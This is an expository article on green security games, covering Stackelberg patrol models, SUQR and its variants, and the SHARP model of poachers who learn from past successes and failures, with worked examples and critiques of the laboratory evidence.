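# Models of attackers who learn from past successes and failures in green security games

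## Repeated patrol games and the usual models of a poacher's choice

Green security games are mathematical models for planning patrols against people who poach, fish or log illegally. They come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The defender has far too few patrols for the area it protects. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 2007 figure of one ranger for every 167 square kilometres, while New York City has about 28 police officers per square kilometre. The attacker decides where to set a snare, cast a net or fell a tree, and usually comes back to do it again.

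With so few rangers, it is important to forecast accurately where attackers will go next. A poacher who has set snares for months has some idea of which spots worked. Since 2015, some researchers have included that experience in their forecasts, building on an older game and a handful of attacker models that leave experience out.

### The game between patrol and poacher

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. The security version was first used at Los Angeles airport, and later in air-marshal scheduling, port patrols and ticket inspection on trains.

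The defender has a few patrols and many targets. In a park, a target is typically a grid cell of one square kilometre. Poachers could learn from a fixed timetable which cells are unpatrolled, so the defender draws each day's assignment at random from a strategy chosen in advance. The strategy gives every target i a coverage xᵢ, the probability that a patrol is there. The coverages add up to at most the number of patrols. The attacker knows the coverages but not the day's draw, and picks one target.

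Each target carries a reward R and a penalty P for each side. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, give the expected utilities in the usual form, with a for attacker and d for defender:

Uᵃᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)·Rᵃᵢ + xᵢ·Pᵃᵢ

Uᵈᵢ = xᵢ·Rᵈᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)·Pᵈᵢ

If the attacker attacks an unguarded target i, the attacker receives the reward Rᵃᵢ and the defender the penalty Pᵈᵢ. If the target is guarded, the attacker receives the penalty Pᵃᵢ and the defender the reward Rᵈᵢ.

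An invented park has two cells, a rich one with 6 animals and a poor one with 2. The defender sends out one patrol on four days in five, covering the rich cell with probability 0.6 and the poor cell with probability 0.2. An attacker who meets no patrol takes every animal in the cell. One who meets a patrol pays a fine worth 2 animals, and the defender gains nothing from the catch. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the rich cell and 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 in the poor cell.

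Coverages of 0.6 and 0.2 leave the attacker indifferent between the two cells. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that attackers always maximise expected utility and, when indifferent, choose the option that suits the defender. Here that is the poor cell, for an expected loss of 1.6 animals. On that assumption, these coverages are the best this defender can choose. If the attacker goes to the rich cell instead, which is equally rational, the expected loss is 2.4 animals.

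Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that this kind of fragility is the normal case. If both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the defender's best commitment either involves no randomising or leaves the attacker an equally good reply that hurts the defender. Payoffs in a security game have more structure than random ones, so the theorem does not automatically apply. It is still a good reason not to base a park's protection on the assumption that poachers are perfectly rational and break ties in the defender's favour.

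### What is different about parks and fisheries

Airport security is mostly a game against one rare, well-prepared attack. *When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) introduced green security games as a separate class because parks and fisheries face many attackers who strike often. These attackers put little time and effort into any single attack, so they are unlikely to watch patrols closely or calculate carefully. They also leave behind snares and nets, which give the defender data. The game therefore runs over many rounds. In each round, such as a month, the defender keeps one patrol strategy while guards draw new assignments from it and attackers respond.

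Researchers disagree about how much attackers know about the current strategy. Yang and colleagues assume perfect knowledge because rangers know that some villagers tell poachers when a patrol leaves and where it is going. Fang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and instead model attackers as responding to a mix of recent strategies.

Assuming that one attacker chooses one target is also a simplification. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, point out that poachers can have many snares set at once, and that the number varies with the season. Most green security models handle this by counting every snare as a separate attack.

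Mistakes in the early rounds can also do lasting harm. Kar and colleagues warn that when rounds last weeks or months, heavy losses at the start may be "irrecoverable" because the animals are gone. Rangers may also stop trusting the software. A defender may face these early rounds more than once, since a park can change enough to restart the game. Murchison Falls in Uganda, their example, faced an oil refinery and the return of rhinos at the same time, so a forecasting method that becomes accurate only in round five is of limited use there.

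### Quantal response and SUQR

Quantal response replaces the perfect maximiser with an attacker who sometimes chooses worse targets, but chooses them less often the worse they are. The probability of an attack on target i is proportional to exp(λUᵃᵢ). At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches the best response. No tie-breaking rule is necessary, because equally good targets have equal probabilities of attack.

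Planning for a quantal attacker can help even when the defender misjudges the attacker's psychology. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) compared plans built for quantal and perfectly rational attackers in a simulated computer-security game with decoys. The quantal plan did better in all 144 scenarios with a misjudged attacker. The two plans were often nearly identical, and most of the advantage came from ties like the one in the two-cell park. Simulated attacks on computers are only weak evidence about how poachers behave.

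Quantal response still assumes that people calculate expected utility and then slip. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, dropped that assumption. Their model, subjective utility quantal response or SUQR, keeps the exponential but applies it to a weighted sum of what the attacker can see:

SUᵢ = ω₁xᵢ + ω₂Rᵃᵢ + ω₃Pᵃᵢ

qᵢ = exp(SUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(SUⱼ)

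Here qᵢ is the probability of an attack on target i, and the sum runs over all targets. Adding a probability to a reward looks odd, because in theory they should be multiplied. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may decide by simple rules of thumb.

In the two-cell park, suppose the weight on coverage is −4 and the weight on animals is 0.5. The fine is the same in both cells, so its term cancels. The rich cell scores −4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 6 = 0.6 and the poor cell scores −4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. The exponentials are 1.82 and 1.22, so the rich cell gets about 60% of attacks and the poor cell about 40%. Quantal response on expected utility would give 50% each for any λ.

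Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten games with eight targets and three guards. The weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, so ten extra percentage points of coverage deterred people about as much as 2.7 extra points of reward attracted them. On 100 other sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases, against 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs as two further features lowered SUQR's rate to 44%.

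The weights vary somewhat between groups of players and games. The weight on coverage was −11.0 for current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit and −15.29 for online workers, who played a larger game with 24 targets. The signs of the weights and their order of importance stayed the same. The intelligence experts were not perfect maximisers either, since patrols planned against SUQR, even with the online workers' weights, beat patrols planned against a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 games the experts played, 19 times with statistical significance.

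The fitting method is maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which the recorded attacks would have been most probable. With Nᵢ attacks on target i, the quantity to maximise is

log L(ω) = Σᵢ Nᵢ · log qᵢ(ω)

This function is concave, so a search for its maximum cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Sinha, Kar and Tambe note in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) that SUQR is equivalent to conditional logistic regression, a standard statistical method for modelling choices among listed options.

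Even with a single peak, more than one pair of weights can fit the data equally well. If rangers record 100 snares in the two-cell park, 60 in the rich cell and 40 in the poor one, weights of −4 and 0.5 fit almost perfectly. So do weights of 0 and 0.1, which describe a poacher who ignores patrols. Both pairs put the rich cell 0.4 ahead, so we cannot tell them apart from these 100 snares, and a thousand more under the same coverage would not help.

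### Many kinds of attacker, or no model at all

SUQR gives every attacker the same weights, whereas Bayesian SUQR, from Yang and colleagues, lets them vary between attackers. When the researchers fitted separate weights to each of about 760 experimental subjects, the model gave the average choice 1.7 times the probability it had with a single set of weights. The weights looked roughly normally distributed. Rangers seldom know who set a snare, so the method treats each such snare as the work of a different person and estimates a separate weight vector for it. When rangers catch a poacher who confesses to earlier crimes, his record gives a better estimate, and the method combines the two kinds of data. The defender then picks the strategy with the highest expected utility over the distribution of weights. This method was originally used in PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security),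 which Yang and colleagues designed for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda.

Robust SUQR has no distribution. Haskell, Kar and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS*, developed it with the US Coast Guard against illegal fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico, where they thought the data too thin to justify any assumption about how weights vary. They too estimate one weight vector per incursion. The defender then prepares for whichever of these attacker types would do the most damage:

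max over x of [ min over ω of Σᵢ Uᵈᵢ(x)·qᵢ(ω | x) ]

The method works with as little as one observation. In simulations on a grid of 625 sea cells, it beat both SUQR with fixed weights and a plan with no attacker model. But Haskell and colleagues scored each plan by its worst case over attacker types, which is what Robust SUQR maximises, so the win is less impressive.

Both methods rely on weight vectors that are each fitted to one attack, which Fang and colleagues show is risky. If two targets have almost equal coverage and an attacker very slightly prefers the less guarded one, the choice is close to a coin toss. If the attack lands on the more guarded target, maximum likelihood gives a coverage weight of plus infinity, which describes an attacker who always seeks out patrols. If it lands on the less guarded target, the estimate is minus infinity. Bayesian SUQR may dilute such estimates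 by averaging over many attacks. Robust SUQR seems more vulnerable to them, since it keeps only the outermost weight vectors and plans for the most harmful of them.

Maximin does away with the attacker model. The defender chooses the strategy whose worst possible result is least bad, wherever the attack falls. Yang and colleagues, and Kar and colleagues after them, use it in the first round, when there is nothing to learn from yet. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, it coincides with the Stackelberg solution, as De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, observe. The two-cell park is not zero-sum, because the fine hurts the poacher without helping the defender, and so the plans come apart:

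| Plan | Coverage (rich, poor) | Animals lost if the attack is on the rich cell | Animals lost if it is on the poor cell | Expected loss against the SUQR attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg | 0.60, 0.20 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.08 |
| Maximin | 0.70, 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Best against SUQR | 0.74, 0.06 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 1.78 |

Maximin loses 1.8 animals per attack whatever the poacher does. A correct SUQR model reduces that loss only slightly here, and a wrong one can increase it by more than that. Real parks have more cells and more to gain from a good model, but a plan based on any attacker model still has to do better than Maximin.

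### Exposure

Observing more snares under the same coverage could not distinguish a cautious poacher from an indifferent one. Kar and colleagues describe this problem using terms partly borrowed from computer security. The attack surface is the space of all combinations of the features an attacker weighs, which in their experiments are coverage, animal density, penalty and distance from the starting point. A target profile is one point in that space, the feature values of a particular place in a particular round. For example, one corner cell of their game map had the profile (0.25, 2, −1, 4) in the first round, meaning coverage of 0.25, an animal density of 2, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4. Several cells can share a profile, and a cell's profile can change between rounds.

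A profile is exposed in a round if attackers met it in that round, and unexposed otherwise. Animals, penalties and distances were fixed in these experiments, so only a change in coverage could expose new profiles. Kar and colleagues attribute poor early forecasts to the small number of profiles exposed, which extra attacks on the same profiles do not increase. Sinha and colleagues reach the same conclusion from learning theory. They argue that the data must show responses to a variety of defender strategies, and that many attacks against a few strategies are a poor substitute.

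In the two-cell park, one round of Maximin would be enough to tell the two poachers apart. With coverage of 0.7 in the rich cell and 0.1 in the other, the poacher with weights −4 and 0.5 directs 40% of attacks at the rich cell, while the one who ignores patrols still directs 60% there.

### Where people attacked, and whether it paid

Even with perfect exposure, all the SUQR models ignore whether past attacks succeeded. In the example of the 100 snares, rangers should find about 36 of the 60 in the rich cell, where coverage is 0.6, and about 8 of the 40 in the poor cell, where it is 0.2. The likelihood uses the coverages and the number of snares placed in each cell, but not the number found. If the rangers had found only 10 snares in the rich cell, SUQR would fit the same weights and make the same forecast for next month. Coverage represents how often attacks should fail, but a poacher with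 a few snares knows only how often his own did. Bayesian and Robust SUQR draw more weight vectors from the same record, but they also leave out the outcomes.

Newer forecasting methods have mostly taken a different approach. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) replaces the linear and Gaussian-process models of recent years with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The model predicts snares from features such as the previous month's patrol effort, distance to the park boundary, elevation and land cover. These describe the place in much more detail, but the listed features do not include the poacher's past successes or failures.

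Kar and colleagues list this omission first among their criticisms of existing models, and they repeat the criticism in the longer journal version, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016). Their own model, SHARP, adds a memory of successes and failures. It assumes that a poacher whose snares keep disappearing from one kind of place will tend to try a different kind next time, a behaviour that SUQR cannot represent.

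## Whether people return to what worked: laboratory evidence

Kar and colleagues used an online game as the basis for assuming that people return to what worked. The game gave them a full record of every player's choices and results, which poachers don't keep for their snares.

### The poaching game

In the game from Kar and colleagues, each player acts as a poacher choosing where to snare a hippopotamus. The screen shows a Google Maps view of a park, divided into a five-by-five grid. Nine rangers protect nine of the 25 cells at a time. A heat map shows each cell's coverage, from green for low to red for high, and a player who selects a cell sees its exact coverage, reward and penalty. As in the standard game, the player can't see which cells are protected that day.

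Each of the four layouts has 96 animals. In one, the animals crowd towards the centre of the park, in another they crowd towards the edges, and in the other two they are scattered at random, with no more than ten in a cell. A successful poacher earns the number of animals in the cell minus a penalty for the distance travelled, and the defender loses the full number.

Kar and colleagues recruited their players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The players read a story about the hardships of a poacher's life and played two trial games, then a third that screened out anyone who had misunderstood the rules. Each group was assigned one layout and one method of planning patrols, but every group faced Maximin patrols in the first round. After each round, the researchers refitted the attacker model to that group's attacks, computed new coverages and invited the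 same people back, for five rounds in all.

Keeping online workers in a study for weeks is hard, so players had to commit to all five rounds in advance, and the researchers sent them repeated reminders. Players earned 50 cents per round and $2.50 for finishing, plus a bonus that depended on the reward or penalty of the cell they attacked. The average payment was $7.60, so roughly a third of a typical finisher's money came from the bonus. Groups started with 42 to 49 players, and on average 38 played all five rounds. The 20 groups took an average of 2.3 weeks each, or 46 weeks in total.

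The experiments were mainly meant to compare attacker models, and SHARP performed best. Their records also show what people did after a success or a failure.

### Winners and losers

Of the players who had succeeded in one round, 75.2% on average attacked a similar target profile in the next. Of those who had failed, 52.45% did. These averages cover four planning methods, two layouts and every pair of consecutive rounds, and the difference is statistically significant. In one group the gap between rounds two and three was much wider, at 80% against 33.43%. (The second number is probably a misprint for one third, since no share of fewer than 50 people comes to 33.43%.)

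Kar and colleagues measure similarity by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points on the attack surface. The corner cell described earlier has coverage of 0.25 and two animals. A cell with the same coverage but three animals is 1 unit away from it, while a cell with two animals but coverage of 0.75 is only half a unit away, even though it is three times as heavily guarded. On these raw scales, a player who returns to the same cell has almost certainly returned to a "similar" profile, even if the rangers have since reinforced the cell heavily.

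The paper does not say how close two profiles must be to count as similar, so it is unclear how often a player choosing at random would have landed on a similar one. Kar and colleagues infer that success draws people back and that failure drives them away. Yet on average, more than half of those who failed went back to something similar. If random choice would have produced, say, 30%, then even the players who failed returned more often than chance. The percentages show only that players returned more often after success than after failure.

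Even that difference could arise without any learning. People who failed had picked guarded cells more often than people who succeeded, and people who pick guarded cells may be more likely to switch cells for reasons other than failure.

In a hypothetical group of 100 players, none reacts to results. Fifty are settlers, who choose cells with coverage of 0.1 and return to a similar cell 90% of the time. The other fifty are wanderers, who choose cells with coverage of 0.5 and return 45% of the time. On average, the rangers catch 5 settlers and 25 wanderers. The 70 winners are mostly settlers, so about 74% of them return. The 30 losers are mostly wanderers, so only 52.5% of them return. These return rates are very close to the real averages, even though the example uses invented numbers and involves no learning.

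A clean test would compare winners and losers who had chosen the same cell at the same coverage, or at least the same target profile, because their results would differ only through the rangers' random draw. The 2015 paper does not report this comparison. The extended version, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games*, reports a new Mechanical Turk experiment on how far past successes and failures affect later decisions.

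Some features of the original game probably make the gap smaller. A defender who learns from past attacks tends to reinforce the cells that people like, which gives winners a reason to move on. Players could also see the exact coverage on the screen, so they learned nothing new about their chances from the result of one attack, and a rational player would have ignored it. Poachers have no heat map, so a missing snare gives them real information about where rangers go. If players react even to uninformative results, poachers may well react more strongly to theirs. But the stakes are also very different, and a player who loses a few cents may not behave like a poacher who loses his snares or goes to prison.

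### The treasure hunt

Nicole Sintov and Milind Tambe also worked with Abbasi, Short and colleagues on *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015), which used a different game. The game was about theft on a metro system, where thieves look for opportunities as they go instead of planning attacks in advance. The researchers presented the game to players as a treasure hunt, because asking people to behave illegally might have biased their choices.

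The metro has six stations, which hold between 2 and 10 stars each and 40 stars in total. Two officers patrol three stations each. A player who arrives at a station with no officer collects its stars, and one who meets an officer gets nothing but is not fined. Players can see what share of the officers' time is spent at each station, but not where the officers currently are. After each visit, the player can stay and try the same station again or travel to another, which takes longer the further away it is. A game ends when 100 units of time run out, or earlier with a 10% chance after each visit. 167 people passed the checks and played four games each, for $1 plus one cent per star.

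The memoryless model here is a form of SUQR. It has weights for a station's stars, coverage, distance and number of connections, with separate sets for when the player can and cannot see an officer. In a further analysis of the same games, the team added two weights for staying at the current station. The fitted values were −0.9666 after a failure there and 0.1452 after a success.

SUQR puts its weighted sum in an exponent, so a failure multiplies the odds of staying by exp(−0.9666), or about 0.38, and a success multiplies them by exp(0.1452), or about 1.16. A player who would otherwise stay half the time would stay about 28% of the time after a failure and 54% after a success, so failure had a much larger effect than success.

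Some of this behavior may be sensible. In the poaching game, the rangers' positions in one round don't help predict their positions in the next. In the metro, officers move from station to station, so an officer may still be at the same station, or one stop away, a moment later. A player who fails at a station also sees an officer there, so the weight for failure combines a reaction to the bad result with a guess about where the officer will be next.

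Some evidence counts against the good-sense explanation. Abbasi and colleagues tried models in which players respond to coverage projected from what they have just seen, and these fitted worse than models that used the officers' long-run average coverage. But the players did not know the rule by which the officers moved, so they might still have projected coverage, only more crudely than the models did.

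The improvement in fit is also modest compared with that of a memoryless model. The team compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters and is better when lower. The two weights for staying lowered it from 8442.6 to 8390.7. Abbasi and colleagues had already reached 8363.9 with no memory of results, by passing coverage through a curve for how people perceive probabilities. A version that also measured each station's stars relative to the player's current station reached 8361.8. All three improved models had a typical prediction error of 0.164, to three decimal places. The team did not fit the curve and the memory weights together, so it is unclear whether memory would still have helped once the curve was in place, which matters for SHARP because it uses both.

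The effect also depended on how many stars a station held. At stations with more than the median number, winners stayed more often than losers in every set of games and on every map. This pattern did not hold at poorer stations. Winning two stars at a poor station gives a player little reason to stay. Likewise, a successful snare in a park cell with few animals may be a poor reason to expect the poacher to return.

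### Repeat victimisation

The two weights were meant to capture what criminologists call repeat victimisation: a house that has been burgled once is more likely than other houses to be burgled again, especially soon afterwards. The evidence for this pattern comes from real crimes, so it does not depend on how online workers approach a game.

Criminologists usually offer two explanations for why the same house is burgled again. One is that a burglar who got away with it knows the way in and what is left to take, so he comes back or tells a friend. The other is that the house was always an easy target, perhaps because of a weak lock or a hidden back door, and one burglar after another notices. Only the first explanation involves learning from success, and both can be true of the same street.

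The second explanation is a concern for poaching forecasts because repeated attacks on a cell may simply reflect the cell's features. A model with good data on animals, terrain and access would then predict those attacks without modeling memory. If the first explanation is right, the forecast should change after a successful attack even when the cell's features stay the same.

### Players who settle and players who roam

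Real players include settlers and wanderers like those in the invented example. *Know Your Adversary* (2016) found that players in a game of this kind fall into several distinct groups. But the game ended at random, so some people made many more choices than others, which might have contributed to the differences. In *Adversaries Wising Up* (2016), Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues repeated the experiment and let everyone make at least 50 attacks. They recruited 215 people and excluded 24 who failed a check on the instructions.

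They gave each player a mobility score, the share of possible moves on which the player changed station. The players again fell into three groups, which differed greatly in how well they chose. The table ranks stations by expected stars per unit of time, with 1 the best of the six. It also gives the λ of a quantal response model fitted to each group, where 0 means choosing at random.

| Group | Mobility score | Average rank of the stations attacked | λ |
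|---|---|---|---|
| Low mobility | 10% or less | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| Medium mobility | Between 10% and 70% | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| High mobility | 70% or more | 3.0 | 0.07 |

The correlation between mobility and the average expected value of the stations attacked was −0.9. Part of this comes from how the measure is defined, because it counts expected stars per unit of time. Attacking the same station again takes one unit of time, while reaching a distant one may take three, so staying put tends to raise the value. The correlation between mobility and players' final scores was also negative but weaker, at −0.36.

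These groups make the selection problem a practical concern in the poaching game. Some people stay where they are and also choose well, while others move constantly and choose almost at random. Any comparison that pools them will find that successful players return more often, even if success doesn't cause them to return.

But people also changed during the game. Abbasi and colleagues divided the 50 attacks into five blocks of ten and reclassified the players in each one. The low-mobility group grew over time, the high-mobility group shrank, and a rising share of all attacks went to the best station. Fixed player types cannot explain that shift. It would occur if attackers tried several places and settled on one that worked, or if they needed time to understand the coverage figures on the screen.

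### A model of remembered results

Instance-based learning is a theory from cognitive science that describes how a person might settle on a station through experience. The player stores each result at a station as a memory and later judges the station by a weighted average of what comes to mind. If xᵢⱼ is the payoff in memory i of station j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of recalling it, then the station's value is

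Vⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ·xᵢⱼ

Payoffs that the player has met often or recently are easier to recall. In a simplified version without random noise, the probability of recalling a payoff is proportional to

[Σ (number of attacks since each time it occurred)^(−d)]^(1/τ)

Here d is the rate of forgetting, unrelated to SHARP's discounting parameter, and τ controls how strongly the easiest memory dominates the others.

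Suppose a player took 8 stars from a station four attacks ago and three attacks ago, but met an officer there on the last attack. With d = 0.5 and τ = 1, the payoff of 8 has a weight of 1/√4 + 1/√3 = 1.08, and the payoff of 0 has a weight of 1. The station's estimated value is now 8 × 1.08/2.08, or about 4.2 stars, compared with 5.3 for a plain average of the three results. The recent failure has almost as much weight as the two older successes combined, so the player may well try somewhere else.

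Instance-based learning is psychologically plausible, but it did not predict the attacks especially well. Abbasi and colleagues compared it with quantal response, SUQR and versions of both that they updated every ten attacks. Over all players, the typical error was 0.23 for both instance-based learning and the updated SUQR, and 0.25 for ordinary quantal response. Among low-mobility players, instance-based learning had an error of 0.50, against 0.17 for the updated SUQR. This is surprising, because these are the players who most appear to keep returning to what worked.

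The comparison somewhat favoured the updated models, which received new counts of where people had attacked after every ten attacks, while instance-based learning had to predict all changes in behaviour from two fixed parameters. But those counts did not include whether the attacks had succeeded. In this game, modelling how people remembered their results added little or nothing to forecasts that were regularly updated with where people attacked.

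Instance-based learning would be hard to use in a park because it needs each attacker's own history of successes and failures, which rangers seldom have. At best, rangers know how many attacks of a certain kind succeeded and how many failed across all attackers.

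## How past successes and failures change the predicted next attack

SHARP (Stochastic Human behavior model with AttRactiveness and Probability weighting) uses only those totals. It starts from a forecast based on the features of each place, then raises the forecast where attacks on that kind of place have mostly succeeded and lowers it where they have mostly failed. The starting forecast comes from a modified version of SUQR, because plain SUQR performed poorly on the first results of the poaching game.

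### A model that sends poachers to the rangers

Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR to first-round attacks by 48 players, who chose cells with moderate to very low coverage and avoided the most heavily guarded ones. The fitted weight on coverage was nevertheless positive in all their experiments, which, taken literally, would mean that poachers seek out rangers. The weight was 2.876 on the layout with animals in the centre and 1.435 on the one with animals at the edges.

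Suppose that nine rangers stand permanently in nine of 25 otherwise identical cells, so that coverage is 1 in those nine and 0 in the other 16. With a weight of 2.876, a guarded cell is exp(2.876), or about 17.7, times as likely to attract an attack as an empty one. The predicted share of attacks on guarded cells is then

9 × 17.7 / (9 × 17.7 + 16) ≈ 91%

The smaller weight gives 70%. A defender who trusted either number would stop randomising and wait for the poachers to walk into the rangers.

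Kar and colleagues proved that whenever the weight on coverage is positive, the defender's best reply to a SUQR attacker is a pure strategy, with every ranger in a fixed cell. Extra coverage then attracts more attacks to a cell and also makes more of them fail. These effects multiply, so coverage is more effective when the defender concentrates it. If one ranger splits his time evenly between two identical cells, he stops half the attacks. If he stays in one of them, the model with a weight of 2.876 predicts that 95% of attackers will come to that cell and fail.

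Real attackers would go to the unguarded cell and succeed every time. Kar and colleagues point out that if cells with four animals were left unguarded, the defender would lose four animals per attack, a far worse result than with Maximin.

One suspected reason SUQR went wrong is that it treats probability linearly, so going from 10% to 20% coverage counts as much as going from 80% to 90%. The first-round patrols may also have contributed. The weights on reward also had the wrong sign, at −0.186 and −0.21, which would mean that poachers preferred areas with fewer animals. Under Maximin, both wrong signs can come from one reasonable preference.

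For example, take three cells with 2, 3 and 6 animals and coverages of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. This is a Maximin pattern, since the defender expects to lose 1.8 animals wherever the attack falls. Suppose players prefer the middle cell, so that it must have the highest score. Moving from the first cell to the middle one adds 0.3 of coverage and one animal, and moving from the middle cell to the last adds another 0.3 of coverage and three animals. The second move adds the same coverage and more animals than the first, yet it lowers the score while the first raises it, so a weighted sum must give animals a negative weight. The weight on coverage must then be positive for the first move to raise the score. A preference for intermediate cells, fitted to Maximin patrols, would therefore produce the same two signs that Kar and colleagues found.

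With a curve for perceived coverage, a model can also predict that a poacher who is drawn to animals and fears rangers will prefer the middle cell. This can happen if a rise in coverage from 0.1 to 0.4 looks small to the poacher and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 looks large.

### Coverage as the attacker perceives it

Kar and colleagues took their curve from the psychologists Richard Gonzalez and George Wu. It turns a true probability p into a perceived one:

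f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The perceived odds are the true odds raised to the power γ, then multiplied by δ. If γ is above 1, the curve is S-shaped and makes small probabilities smaller and large ones larger. If γ is below 1, the curve has an inverse S-shape and does the opposite. δ raises or lowers the whole curve.

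Coverage of 0.25 has true odds of 1/3. With δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, the perceived odds are 2.2 × (1/3)^2.4 ≈ 0.158, so the attacker perceives coverage of about 0.136 instead of 0.25.

P-SUQR is SUQR with f(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ. Kar and colleagues also added the curve f to Bayesian and Robust SUQR, so all the models they tested against SHARP had it. With the curve, the weight on coverage became negative, as common sense suggests it should be. The fitted curves were S-shaped on every layout and barely changed over the rounds.

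If poachers' perception of coverage follows an S-shaped curve, a defender who spreads patrols very thinly deters hardly anyone. In one first-round fit (δ = 1.2, γ = 1.6, coverage weight −3.28), raising a cell's coverage from zero to 10% cuts the odds of an attack there by 11%, while raising it from 40% to 50% cuts them by 41%.

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, has the opposite curve in its standard form, with people overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. Prelec notes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that this makes people especially averse to unlikely losses, such as rare accidents. Such a poacher would worry a great deal about a 5% chance of meeting a ranger, which a poacher with an S-shaped curve would nearly ignore.

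The S-shape has some independent support. Kar and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found it, including one with people in Uganda, India and Ethiopia. Abbasi and colleagues also found it in the metro game, but only in some of their models. The table shows how three fitted curves transform different levels of coverage.

| Fitted model | δ | γ | 10% coverage | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
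| Poaching game, SHARP | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3% | 17% | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| Metro game, SUQR | 3.4 | 1.6 | 9% | 37% | 77% | 95% | 99% |
| Metro game, quantal response | 1.8 | 0.6 | 33% | 48% | 64% | 78% | 87% |

The two metro curves describe the same players in the same games, but the one from the SUQR model is S-shaped and the one from the quantal response model has the inverse S shape of prospect theory. The quantal response model assumes that players respond to expected reward, and it uses coverage projected from what a player has just seen. The S-shape is better supported because the SUQR model fitted better, with an AIC about 260 lower, but the shape clearly depends on the rest of the model.

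Psychologists know this problem well. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, fitted 256 combinations of value, weighting and choice functions to experimental data and found that these functions interact significantly. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* similarly criticises the classic studies supporting the inverse S because their estimates required assumptions about the form of the functions.

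The two S-shaped curves also differ from each other. The poaching curve underweights coverage below about 42%, while the metro curve underweights it only below about 13%. So in the poaching game, players apparently saw 25% coverage as lower than it was, while in the metro they saw it as higher. If 25% is a common level of coverage in a park, it matters a lot which curve is right.

In the poaching game at least, the S-shape does not depend on one formula. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* reports that two alternatives produced the same shape but less accurate predictions. One used Prelec's weighting function. The other used a utility closer to prospect theory, in which perceived probabilities multiply the payoffs instead of entering a weighted sum.

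The curve may still depend on the heat map. Psychologists have found that people weigh probabilities differently when they learn them from experience than when someone tells them the numbers. Poachers, unlike the players, mostly have to learn from experience. The curve seems a sensible fix for SUQR but weak evidence of how poachers perceive risk.

### Animals and distance as separate features

A poacher's reward in the game already includes the cost of the trip, rounded to a whole number:

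Rᵃᵢ = round(φᵢ − ζ·Dᵢ/D_max)

Here φᵢ is the animal density, Dᵢ is the distance from the starting point, D_max is the largest distance on the map, and ζ is the importance of distance. Kar and colleagues tested whether P-SUQR would predict better with animals and distance as separate features. They compared four versions, all of which included perceived coverage and the penalty. They randomly split the first-round attacks into training and test data ten times and summed the squared errors in the predicted attack probabilities.

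| Other features | Error, animals in the centre | Error, animals at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.1965 | 0.2065 |
| Animal density | 0.2031 | 0.2156 |
| Reward and distance | 0.1985 | 0.2625 |
| Animal density and distance | 0.1025 | 0.1136 |

Using animal density and distance together roughly halved the error, which was a statistically significant improvement, and SHARP uses both features. This is plausible because people may dislike a long walk more or less than the game's designers assumed.

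But the errors in the last two rows are surprisingly different. Apart from the rounding, reward is a weighted sum of animals and distance, so a model with reward and distance can match the predictions of one with animals and distance by using a different weight on distance. Rounding changes a reward by at most half an animal, which hardly seems enough to double the error. It is also odd that adding distance to reward made the predictions worse on both layouts. Perhaps the fitting procedure found poor weights for the third version, in which case the test exaggerates the benefit of separating the features.

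### Scoring a kind of place

SHARP tracks past successes and failures by target profile rather than by cell. If the defender doubles a cell's coverage, the cell has a new profile, and its old record affects the forecast only to the extent that the old profile resembles the profiles now being assessed.

The vulnerability of a profile in one round is

V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

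A profile's vulnerability runs from −1, when every attack failed, to 1, when every attack succeeded. If attackers strike a profile eight times in the first round and rangers stop two attacks, its vulnerability is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. If they attack it four times in the second round and rangers stop three, its vulnerability is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5.

Attractiveness, A, is the average vulnerability over the rounds so far, which is 0 here. Pooling the attacks from both rounds would instead give seven successes and five failures, for a score of about 0.17. Averaging by round gives the four attacks in the second round as much influence as the eight in the first. Within a round, only the proportion of successes matters, so one success in one attack and forty in forty both give a vulnerability of 1.

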